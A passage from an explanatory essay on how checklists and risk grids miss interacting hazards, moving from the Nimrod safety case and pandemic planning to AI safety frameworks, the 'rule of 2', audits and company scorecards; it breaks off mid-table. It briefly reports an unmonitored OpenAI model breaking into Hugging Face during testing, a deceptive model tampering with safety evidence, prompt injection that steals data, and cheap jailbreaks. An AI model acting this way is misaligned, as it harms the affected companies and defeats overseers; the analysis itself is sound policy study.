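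Ontario also had less room for improvement. About 61 per cent of its operations were day surgery, compared with about 10 per cent in the eight hospitals of the earlier study, and its death rate was already less than half as high. In the richer hospitals in that study, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant.

Finally, the first study may have overstated the effect. It compared the same hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control group, and every team knew about the project. Ontario's study had a similar design but included nearly every hospital in the province, whether or not the staff liked the checklist. Its main weakness is that it counted complications from administrative records, which can miss them. But deaths, which are much harder to miss, didn't change significantly either.

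The Ontario compliance figures were of little use for telling good hospitals from bad ones. Of the 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more, though about five would show a significant change by chance alone. If nearly every hospital reports compliance of 98 per cent or more, a patient can learn almost nothing from the figure about which group a hospital belongs to.

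Both studies show that a record of completed items can be a poor guide to outcomes, which gives readers good reason to be cautious. But neither measured how safe patients, managers or ministers thought surgery had become, so they don't show that readers trusted these records too much.

### The fire on Nimrod XV230

The loss of a British military aircraft comes closer to showing this, because an official inquiry examined both those who wrote a safety assessment and those who accepted it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, 11 minutes later the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within another minute, the fire had broken through the hull and the aircraft had lost pressure. All 14 people on board died.

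The aircraft had a dry bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank that is not meant to hold fuel. The bay contained fuel couplings and part of a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. Fuel got into the bay, either from a leaking coupling or from an overflow during the refuelling, and the exposed surface of the duct set it alight. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls this a "pure technical failure". It was also an interaction between the fuel and the hot duct, which together destroyed the aircraft. A leak into a cool bay would have needed repair, and a hot duct in a bay without fuel was normal.

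Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the danger to three stages of design spread over 20 years. Engineers fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 they added an air-conditioning unit that kept part of the duct hot for long periods in flight. In about 1989 they installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, which created a new way for fuel to escape.

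A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up one for the Nimrod in the years before the accident. The defence research company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE Systems went through the aircraft zone by zone, listed the hazards in each and recorded their status.

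This was a good way to look for this kind of danger. ASEMS's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, guidance from the Ministry of Defence, describes the method as a way to examine systems that have unrelated functions but sit close together. Someone who checks the fuel system and the hot-air system separately might find nothing wrong with either, while someone who looks into the bay can see both. The method covers physical closeness, which STPA's diagrams usually leave out.

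The zonal analysis did find the duct, and the fire risk from it was listed as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems never assessed H73 properly and left it both "Open" and "Unclassified", which is like giving a risk a row in a coverage grid and leaving the cell nearly empty. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, the company left 40 per cent of all the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified".

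Nimrod is therefore a better example of an empty cell that people should have taken as a warning, but didn't, than of a risk that a table could not represent. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and that it "missed the key dangers". H73 was on the list, but nobody had worked out that it was one of the key dangers.

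### How people received the Nimrod safety case

Much of the blame lies with the assessors. According to the Review, BAE Systems planned the work badly, rushed it and made many errors of fact and analysis. When its representatives handed the work over in 2004, they gave the misleading impression that it was finished and did not tell the customer how many hazards were still open. A careful reader could have been misled for a while, since it is reasonable to believe an engineering company about its own work.

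But Haddon-Cave also criticised the readers. The Ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully and signed off the work when it should not have. QinetiQ, whose job was to be sceptical, also failed to check the work properly. Anyone who had counted the hazards in the reports would have found that at least two in five were unresolved. The readers missed gaps they could have seen, which is more troubling than the result of the car experiment, where the experimenters had removed the evidence.

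The project team later had to decide what to do about the open hazards, and it rated H73 as tolerable. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest the assessment had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". He also said that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". Once the team had replaced a blank entry with a reassuring rating, people had much less reason to return to it and question it.

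According to a notice quoted in a pilots' forum thread about the aircraft's paperwork (ShortFatOne and eal401, 2007), the safety case won a bronze award in a BAE Systems innovation scheme. This is a weak source, and an internal award is little evidence of what the people responsible for the aircraft believed. If the notice is accurate, though, some people were proud of a document that had left 40 per cent of its hazards open.

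Confidence in the Nimrod came before the safety case and helped to make it a poor assessment. The Review found that people had assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that this assumption turned the work into what Haddon-Cave called a "tickbox" exercise. The finished document then gave the old belief an official form, which probably made it harder to challenge. In November 2004, shortly after the handover, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which the Review says should have been a wake-up call.

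The Review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is persuasive, since the analysts had already identified the bay and the duct involved. But the Nimrod is one case, studied because an aircraft burned, so it can show how false assurance develops but not how common it is. Other safety cases may have had just as many open hazards without any accident, and if so, nobody has gone back to count them.

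An honest assessment can also go out of date. AAPWG, a British working group on ageing military aircraft, notes that later modifications or changes of use may have invalidated earlier zonal analyses. A good analysis of a Nimrod in 1975 would have been right at the time about a duct that only later stayed hot for hours on end. The equivalent for an AI assistant is a privacy test run before the company enabled email.

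### Pandemic planning in the UK

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, describes a similar gap between confidence and preparation on a national scale. It concluded that the UK had been ill prepared for a pandemic, although in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed it was one of the best-prepared countries.

The government had assessed national risks for years, and a pandemic was prominent among them. The Inquiry found that in these assessments the government relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and concentrated on coping with the disease instead of preventing its spread. It also paid too little attention to how one risk can cause or worsen another. For instance, a new virus may lead to a lockdown that closes schools, and nurses with young children may then have to stay home when hospitals need them most. An assessment can include sensible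 entries for both a pandemic and staff shortages even if no one has planned for the two happening together.

Its recommendations include a new approach to risk assessment that covers a wider range of scenarios and fully analyses how different risks could combine to make an emergency worse. This is very close to the position that people should keep the list and also search for interactions between risks.

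Most of this is about the quality of the assessments. As for the people who read them, the Inquiry found that ministers did not challenge their advisers enough, but also that the advisers gave them too narrow a range of opinion and often suffered from groupthink. A minister who saw only one scenario was in much the same position as a student shown half a fault tree. The Inquiry couldn't establish what ministers would have believed without any risk assessment, so it doesn't show whether the assessments caused their confidence or only failed to correct it.

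### Readers of AI risk grids

No experiment seems to have compared how safe people think an AI system is after seeing a complete or an incomplete risk grid. The nearest evidence is a small survey by Emmerson and colleagues, in which only about half the users of a risk dashboard said they understood what its scores left out. The experiment on the UK's National Risk Register used a risk matrix but tested how well people read the entries, not whether they noticed what was missing.

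A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe the customer-service assistant to three groups of people and ask how many of 100 such assistants would leak customer records within a year. One group would see the full grid, another a grid without the row for malicious actors, and the third no grid. If people with the shorter grid expected fewer leaks than people with the full one, the fault-tree result would apply to grids. Comparing the third group with the others would show whether seeing a completed grid makes people more confident. None of the evidence from cars, hospitals or aircraft includes that comparison.

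The same experiment could test whether readers account for interactions between features. Half of the readers would see two entries marked "tested, no leak", and the other half would see the same entries with a note of which feature was off in each test. If the note made no difference to readers' estimates, recording test conditions would be a much weaker remedy than it appears. Such notes help only readers who compare cells, and the officials who accepted the Nimrod's safety case did not read it closely.

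Until someone runs such a test, it is probably safest to assume that readers of AI grids behave like the mechanics, who allowed for some, but less than half, of what was missing. Adding a row for "other risks" to a grid would be sensible, but it would not solve the problem by itself, because the car's fault tree already had such a category and people attributed too little to it.

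## Whether AI frameworks ask anyone to look across the cells

The critics' case would be much weaker if AI frameworks already required people to search for dangerous combinations. It would then matter little that a coverage grid leaves out interactions, because people would look for them in a separate task.

Four of the best-known frameworks are for general use: NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Three others are frontier safety frameworks, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set out how they will handle catastrophic risks from their most capable models.

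| Framework | Units | How users accept risks | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 72 outcomes to aim for | For the whole system, within limits the user sets | Warns about them, gives no method |
| EU code | Systemic risks | Each one, then overall | Names some sources, gives no method |
| IBM | Individual risks | Not covered, as it is a catalogue | No required search |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 243 security controls | Mostly control by control | Left to the company's own risk process |
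| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | Each threat, then overall | Left to the overall assessment |
| OpenAI | Three capability categories | By category | No threshold for them |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Mostly by level | No general threshold for them |

### Warnings without a method

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, and warns that addressing them individually will not make a system trustworthy. Its main reason is that the characteristics involve trade-offs. For example, a technique that protects privacy may make a system less accurate. Critics of grids could quote the warning in their support, but trade-offs are a different problem from a leak that needs two features at once.

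NIST comes closer to the critics' point in another passage, where it writes that decisions and conditions later in the lifecycle can undermine earlier good intentions, and that the people in charge of one part often can't see the others. The company with the leaking assistant had this problem. But NIST's 72 outcomes don't include a procedure for finding such cases, and a company can leave out any outcome it considers irrelevant.

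One outcome could even encourage the wrong calculation. In it, NIST asks organisations to document the remaining risk, which it defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks. A literal sum leaves out the interaction, so for the assistant it would be zero plus zero. NIST probably used "sum" loosely to mean everything that remains, but a team that adds up its cells would be following the text.

The EU code is stricter about accepting risk. Developers who sign it must identify the systemic risks of their most capable models, meaning severe risks on a large scale. They must always consider four: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They must also explain how they will decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, so accepting the four risks separately is not enough to meet the code's requirements.

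The medical device standard requires the same double judgement and has the same weakness. The code gives no method for combining the separate risks into an overall one, so a developer could reason that four acceptable risks must make an acceptable total. Lazzara described device makers who reasoned this way.

Other parts of the code make this shortcut harder to defend. Developers must write scenarios for how each risk could come about, and a scenario can include any number of conditions. They must also test a model with the kinds of tools it is likely to be used with. The code lists access to tools and other AI systems as a possible source of risk, and two of its nine propensities are collusion and harmful miscoordination with other AI systems. A developer who follows these rules carefully will examine some interactions. But the code organises the scenarios risk by risk, so developers don't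 have to ask whether a moderate ability to manipulate people makes a moderate ability to hack computers more dangerous.

### Catalogues of risks and controls

IBM's Atlas helps people name and look up risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes it as organised by lifecycle stage. A catalogue like this should be assessed by how people use it. It would be unfair to criticise it for lacking an overall judgement, because it has no step where someone accepts or rejects a system.

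A proposal from IBM's own researchers shows how a catalogue can lead people to skip a check. Piorkowski and colleagues assign risks to parts of an AI system. They argue that once someone has identified the risks of one part, such as the model, they may not need to do so again when the parts around it change. A company could then reuse a model's known risks for a new product and examine only the new use and context.

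This would save a lot of money, and for some risks it is reasonable. A model trained on copyrighted text, for example, may reproduce it in any product. Piorkowski and colleagues also recognise that context can make a risk more or less important, noting that attacks through prompts matter less when only a company's own staff can use a model. But Boeing also reused an old assessment when it relied on a subsystem's good record in a tanker aircraft. The company with the assistant would reassess the context when it turned on email, but it would find the leak only if the person doing so asked what the model could already reach.

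The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix lists safeguards instead of risks. The July 2025 version has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and labels each objective with details such as the lifecycle phase and the kind of threat it addresses. A company that restricts access to customer records and secures its email could truthfully report both controls as in place. The matrix also calls for a risk management programme, which might identify a risk from the two in combination, depending on how the company runs it.

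The Alliance links the matrix to an assurance programme called STAR for AI. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers. A higher level adds outside certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that this standard defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act covers risks to the health, safety and rights of people outside it. The standard does include an assessment of a system's effects on others, but the certificate is evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way, and it doesn't prove to customers that the company's product is safe in every configuration.

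### Company thresholds

The AI companies' policies work mostly through thresholds. Each company promises stronger safeguards if a model becomes capable enough in a dangerous area. The table shows which areas have thresholds in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Two | Two | One |
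| Cyberattacks | None | Two | One |
| Automated AI research | One | Two | Two |
| Misaligned AI | One | None | Two, exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | One |

Suppose a model can find some weaknesses in software and is fairly good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords, but reaches no threshold for either ability. An attacker who used both abilities together might break into a company that they couldn't have broken into with either one alone. None of the three policies has a threshold for that combination. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies each also lack a separate threshold for at least one of the two abilities.

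The companies could reasonably reply that many thresholds already describe combinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A model meets it only if people rely on the model heavily and it has both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive people. Google DeepMind's first level for misalignment similarly requires a model both to understand its own situation and to be able to get around basic oversight.

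OpenAI's highest cyber threshold also describes a whole attack. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach it. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it. This requires combining several skills that a grid might put in separate cells.

These policies can represent interactions, and sometimes do so well. But they include only the combinations their writers thought of in advance, and they do not require a search for others. Mylius found this gap when he looked for a systematic way of identifying hazards.

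Anthropic comes closest to asking someone to look across the cells. Its policy requires a public Risk Report every three to six months that analyzes each threat and then gives an overall assessment. Anthropic also promises to explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the risks. In the policy itself, it warns that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. It also warns that a deceptive model might tamper with the evidence people use to judge its safety, which would make the entries in all the other cells unreliable.

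Yet the requirement for an overall assessment is one sentence long and specifies no method and no limit on overall risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. They could act on a dangerous combination of abilities below the thresholds, but a short paragraph concluding that the overall risk is low would also meet the requirement. Anthropic still listed this version as current in early December 2026.

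OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* depends more heavily on its categories. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. Neither condition applies below "High". The internal group that advises OpenAI's leaders on safeguards could raise a concern about a combination of risks across categories, but the thresholds would not prompt it to.

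The safeguards also differ by category, which can matter when two risks combine. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, a High rating for cyber capabilities probably triggers safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, while a High rating for AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. A model that was very good at AI research but poor at hacking might therefore not trigger the misalignment safeguards, even though misalignment in a model that helps build its successors is one of the combinations that worry Anthropic most.

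Another weakness of safeguards that depend on ratings is that underestimating a model's capabilities can also remove the protection that might have caught the result. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

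OpenAI responded partly by no longer tying monitoring to a particular danger. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as one called Sol. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. Such monitoring can work even if nobody predicted which abilities would combine, but it can still miss behaviour that doesn't look worrying at the time.

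In August 2026, OpenAI also said that it was rewriting the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models are approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four dangers as the EU code, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. Neither framework has a row for combinations of risks, though the *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on deciding whether systemic risks are acceptable.

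### The gap in EU law

The EU code covers models, but many interactions arise later, when companies connect models to tools and to each other. Nannini and colleagues argue that no EU instrument requires a taxonomy of risks for "compound" systems, in which several AI agents work together and each may comply with the rules while the group is unsafe. They would like a taxonomy with four kinds of risk:

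- errors that spread from one agent to the next
- unsafe group behaviour from agents that are safe alone
- harms that nobody answers for, because several companies each supplied a part
- small changes that build up until the system is no longer the one that someone assessed

The code's text supports the narrow claim, since its four main dangers are kinds of harm and none concerns how the parts of a system affect each other. Nannini and colleagues also expect the technical standards that the EU is drafting to omit miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents, but the code does name collusion and miscoordination as things to evaluate. A developer who signed the code and ignored them would be breaking a commitment. But this duty falls on the company that makes the model, which may never see the product in which its model interacts with other agents.

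The AI Act imposes a legal duty to look between cells, although it does not list what to look for. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, Article 9 requires that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk be acceptable. It also requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements might affect each other when applied together. Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring a system after its release and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems.

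Nannini and colleagues explain why the duty may be hard to carry out. An agent can choose tools while it is running, including some its provider didn't know about when assessing the system. The people who run those tools often have no contract with the provider and no obligation to answer its questions. The number of possible tool sequences also grows quickly, up to k^n for k tools over n steps, so ten tools and five steps give up to 100,000.

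Timing is another difficulty. The Act as adopted set August 2026 for the start of most high-risk duties, but in March 2026 the European Parliament and the Council backed a delay to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Nannini and colleagues also found that separate committees are writing the standards for AI security and for the security of digital products in general. An AI agent may have to meet both sets, but nobody has published how they fit together.

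The customer-service assistant would probably not be high-risk, so Articles 9 and 72 would not normally apply to it. In the survey of common agents by Nannini and colleagues, an ordinary customer-service agent must follow transparency rules and data protection law, and counts as high-risk only if it contributes to decisions about things like credit or insurance. The assistant also would not fit neatly into the proposed taxonomy, because it is one agent with two features.

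A taxonomy would also be only a start. Darius and colleagues have already produced one for the risks of interacting agents, after finding that earlier research had largely overlooked them. If the EU made a similar one compulsory, companies would have new rows to fill in, and an entry such as "unsafe group behaviour: considered" would have the same problems as a general row for interactions.

### A rule that names the combination

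Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has taken a more practical approach. As Nannini and colleagues describe it, the AEPD's "rule of 2" says that without human oversight an agent should not do all three of the following:

- process input from sources that nobody has vetted
- access sensitive data
- take actions that affect people on its own

Meta's October 2025 security rule allows an AI agent to meet any two of three conditions, but not all three. The rule is based on a similar set of conditions that the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" because together they let an attacker steal data by hiding instructions in text that an agent reads. Meta widened the third condition from communicating with the outside to changing anything.

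The leaking assistant breaks the rule because it reads email from strangers, has access to customer records and sends replies by itself. A reviewer could see this in a few minutes from a list of its features, without running a test or knowing how an attack would work. The company could then remove one of these three features or have a person approve each reply. An official body has now written down one entry in the list of dangerous combinations that Spera's model requires.

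However, the rule is guidance, and it covers a single pattern. It could also miss that pattern if a company splits the work between two agents. One might read outside email and look up records, then pass a draft to a second agent that sends it. If the company treats the draft as trusted because it came from its own software, each agent meets no more than two of the conditions, but the records still leave the company. To prevent this, someone has to apply the rule to both agents together. The exception for human oversight also works only if the human pays attention.

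Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of what its agent can do, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects. Such an inventory would be useful beyond legal compliance, because it would contain what a reviewer needs to apply the rule of 2 and most of the factors that a tester would put into a covering array.

### When a framework becomes a legal duty

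Several US states now require frontier safety frameworks by law. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk mainly by its result. A single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also play one of several roles, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A harm with several causes can easily meet this definition. But the law requires frameworks to describe things like thresholds, safeguards, security and the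 use of outside evaluators, not how the developer looks for combinations of causes.

A promise in a framework becomes more serious once a regulator can fine a company for breaking it, but this also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. "We will assess overall risk" is easy to comply with, whereas "we will test every combination of three tools before release" could lead to a fine if one test is missing. Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic states that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California may not be able to enforce the overall assessment in Anthropic's main policy.

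SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. This might cover some cases of false assurance, such as a developer publishing reassuring results for two dangers while knowing that they were much worse together. A developer that had never checked the combination could more easily claim good faith.

Requiring developers to report serious incidents may do more to reveal interactions. California generally requires a report within 15 days, and New York will require one within 72 hours. A developer must report a qualifying incident whether or not its causes fit any row of the developer's grid. If the reports describe those causes in enough detail, researchers could eventually estimate how many serious AI failures come from combinations of causes, as NIST did for ordinary software.

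### What an auditor could certify

Neither California nor New York requires a regular independent audit of these frameworks, but Illinois will. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

An auditor can most easily certify that a company followed its own framework. This involves checking that the company ran its tests, compared the results with its thresholds and put the promised safeguards in place. If the framework doesn't mention combinations, a company could pass such an audit without examining any. To object, the auditor would need the authority to judge whether the framework is good enough, and a standard to judge it by.

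Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but this review does not cover "substantive outcomes". Another kind of outside reviewer comments publicly on the reasoning in a Risk Report and on any disagreement with its main claims. That reviewer could point out that two threats are worse together. The policy requires this second review only when the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic asks for one, or when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information.

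Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, make a similar distinction between an audit, which examines results, and assurance, which also examines how people produced them. Their assurance process includes a table of good practice for each lifecycle stage, but the assessor also interviews everyone involved, from managers to the people a system affects. From these interviews, the assessor could learn that the privacy team assumed email was off while the email team assumed the assistant had no access to records. So far, Kim and colleagues have tried the process on two systems and discussed it with six experts, so the evidence that it works is early.

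Galdon Clavell and colleagues at the auditing company Eticas grade each risk by its worst result in any test, so that good results can't offset a bad one. Their example uses published tests of whether a 2023 version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses from earlier in a conversation. The model revealed none when asked directly, 51 per cent after seeing one example of a model giving an address away, and 84 per cent after seeing three. The average is 45 per cent, but the risk gets an E, the lowest grade, because the grade is based on the 84 per cent result.

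This is a good rule, and the example shows how much a tester can learn by changing a second condition. But the worst of several separate results still comes from one test. The assistant's two tests both found no leak, so it would get a good grade. That mistake could spread, because Galdon Clavell and colleagues match this one risk to seven outside frameworks so that a single finding can count as evidence for all of them. This saves a lot of repeated work, but if the test left out an important condition, all seven frameworks would show a tick for the same incomplete test.

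In its latest policy, Anthropic has moved its recommendations for the industry away from fixed safety levels and towards written arguments that a model is safe. In an argument, a developer can explain how two dangers affect each other, which a threshold usually can't capture. But Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. This makes an argument harder to audit than a list, and any audit law will face the same trade-off.

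Some commitments about interactions would be specific enough to audit. A developer could promise that no agent, or group of connected agents, will meet all three conditions in the rule of 2 without human approval. It could also promise to test every combination of three tools before release, and a computer could check the test records for missing combinations. An auditor could certify that the developer had kept both promises, but not that its list of tools and conditions included everything that mattered.

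## What company safety scorecards measure and what their totals hide

Few people outside an AI company see what its auditors see, so people who want to compare how carefully companies manage risk often use scorecards. A company can get a respectable total even if one of its marks is very bad. Two of the most detailed scorecards come from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

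### How SaferAI marks published policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from SaferAI, scores the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. It excludes everything else the companies publish, such as research papers, because a company may later drop a practice it described in a paper, whereas a policy commits it to continuing. The criteria draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them.

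A policy scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges it, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent as the detail increases. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24 (SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy). Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18, xAI and NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

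These totals can hide strengths as well as weaknesses. Naver came second from last, but it scored 90 per cent for promising to test its models every three months or whenever their performance grows sixfold. OpenAI scored 0 on the same criterion.

### Marks for looking beyond a fixed list

Some of SaferAI's criteria reward what critics of grids ask for. Two of them cover open-ended red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave without a list of faults to test for. One is for red teaming by the company before it releases a model, and the other is for red teaming by outsiders. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0 on both. The other three, Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA, scored 10 per cent or less, for hints that their testing might find something new.

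Companies could do better than this, as OpenAI already has. An early version of its policy acknowledged that its list of risk categories was almost certainly incomplete, and set up work to find and add new ones.

Other criteria cover risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm. For full marks, a company needs a systematic method such as a fault tree, outside experts who review the results, and a way to update its risk models when red teaming reveals something unexpected. One chain can include conditions from several cells of a grid, so a company that searched for interactions between them would probably earn credit. Meta scored highest, at 41 per cent, because it describes the paths that could lead to each catastrophe it wants to prevent. xAI scored 31 per cent and the others between 4 and 29. No company scored more than 10 per cent for using red-teaming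 results to update its risk models.

Looking for unknown risks counts for 20 per cent of one of the four groups, or 5 per cent of the total score, and risk modelling counts for another 10 per cent of the total. A company that never looked for unknown risks before release could therefore, in principle, score 95 per cent overall. The imaginary company that copies the best of the other policies would score 54 per cent overall, but still only 10 per cent for unknown risks.

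### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute looks at much more than policies. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten). Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

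Seven outside reviewers graded the nine companies, though not every reviewer graded every domain. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade for each domain they graded, and chose how to weigh the indicators within that domain. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
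|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The Institute seems to round scores down to the nearest grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. (The Institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ anyway.)

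The Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A C in one domain could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

A domain grade can also hide a gap that all the companies share. The risk assessment grade covers six indicators, including human uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much a model improves people's ability to do harm. The reviewers found that no company had run such a trial on the model the index examined, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. A coverage grid with a row for these trials would have shown a blank for each of the nine companies.

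### Averages and minimums

A company that gets an A in five domains and an F in the sixth would average (5 × 4 + 0) ÷ 6 = 3.33, a B+. If the overall grade were the lowest domain grade instead, the company would get an F.

The choice also affects the real grades. If Anthropic had scored zero on existential safety, its overall score would have fallen only to about 2.4, which is still a C+. Existential safety is the lowest or joint lowest grade for all nine companies, so the last column of the table also shows the overall grades they would get under a minimum rule. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie on D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail.

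That rule would give Meta and Mistral the same grade, although Meta's average is four times as high. Meta could improve in the other five domains without changing its grade. A minimum is also more sensitive to mistakes than an average. If a company deserves a C in every domain, and each of its six grades is equally likely to be half a point too high or too low, its average will usually be close to the truth. But its lowest grade will be half a point too low unless all six errors are upward, which has a 1 in 64 chance.

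An average score suits a reader who wants to know how careful a company is in general, particularly when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, a company that publishes little about its models might compensate by giving outside experts plenty of time to test them.

Using the minimum score suits cases where one weakness is enough to cause the harm. For example, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get past the safeguards of four leading models and reliably obtain help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but getting past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. An attacker who can use any of the four will pick one that is cheap to break, so the average cost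 is a poor measure of how well protected the public is.

SaferAI averages its four groups, even though they depend on each other. A company can't reduce a danger it has never identified, yet a policy with 0 for identifying risks and 100 per cent for the other three groups would score 75 per cent. For a few criteria, SaferAI takes the higher of two marks because a company can meet them in either of two ways. For instance, strong outside checks of a company's security can replace the company's own evidence.

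Neither an average nor a minimum can represent an interaction like the one in the leaking assistant. An example with two domains, each graded A (4) or F (0), shows why when we measure how far the total falls below 4.

| | Neither weak | Only the first weak | Only the second weak | Both weak | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Harm that needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

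Averaging the marks always makes two weaknesses exactly twice as bad as one, while taking the lowest mark means the second weakness makes no difference. In the last row, the weaknesses cause harm only when both are present. Taking the better of the two marks produces that result, but only for a pair the scorer has already identified.

The breach of Hugging Face involved two linked weaknesses, because OpenAI had underestimated a model's abilities and did not monitor that model. In the Institute's index, testing for dangerous abilities falls under risk assessment, and internal monitoring falls under existential safety. Two companies could get the same poor grades in both domains even if only one of them had both weaknesses in the same model.

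### Why the rankings differ

Five companies appear in both scorecards.

| Company | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 |
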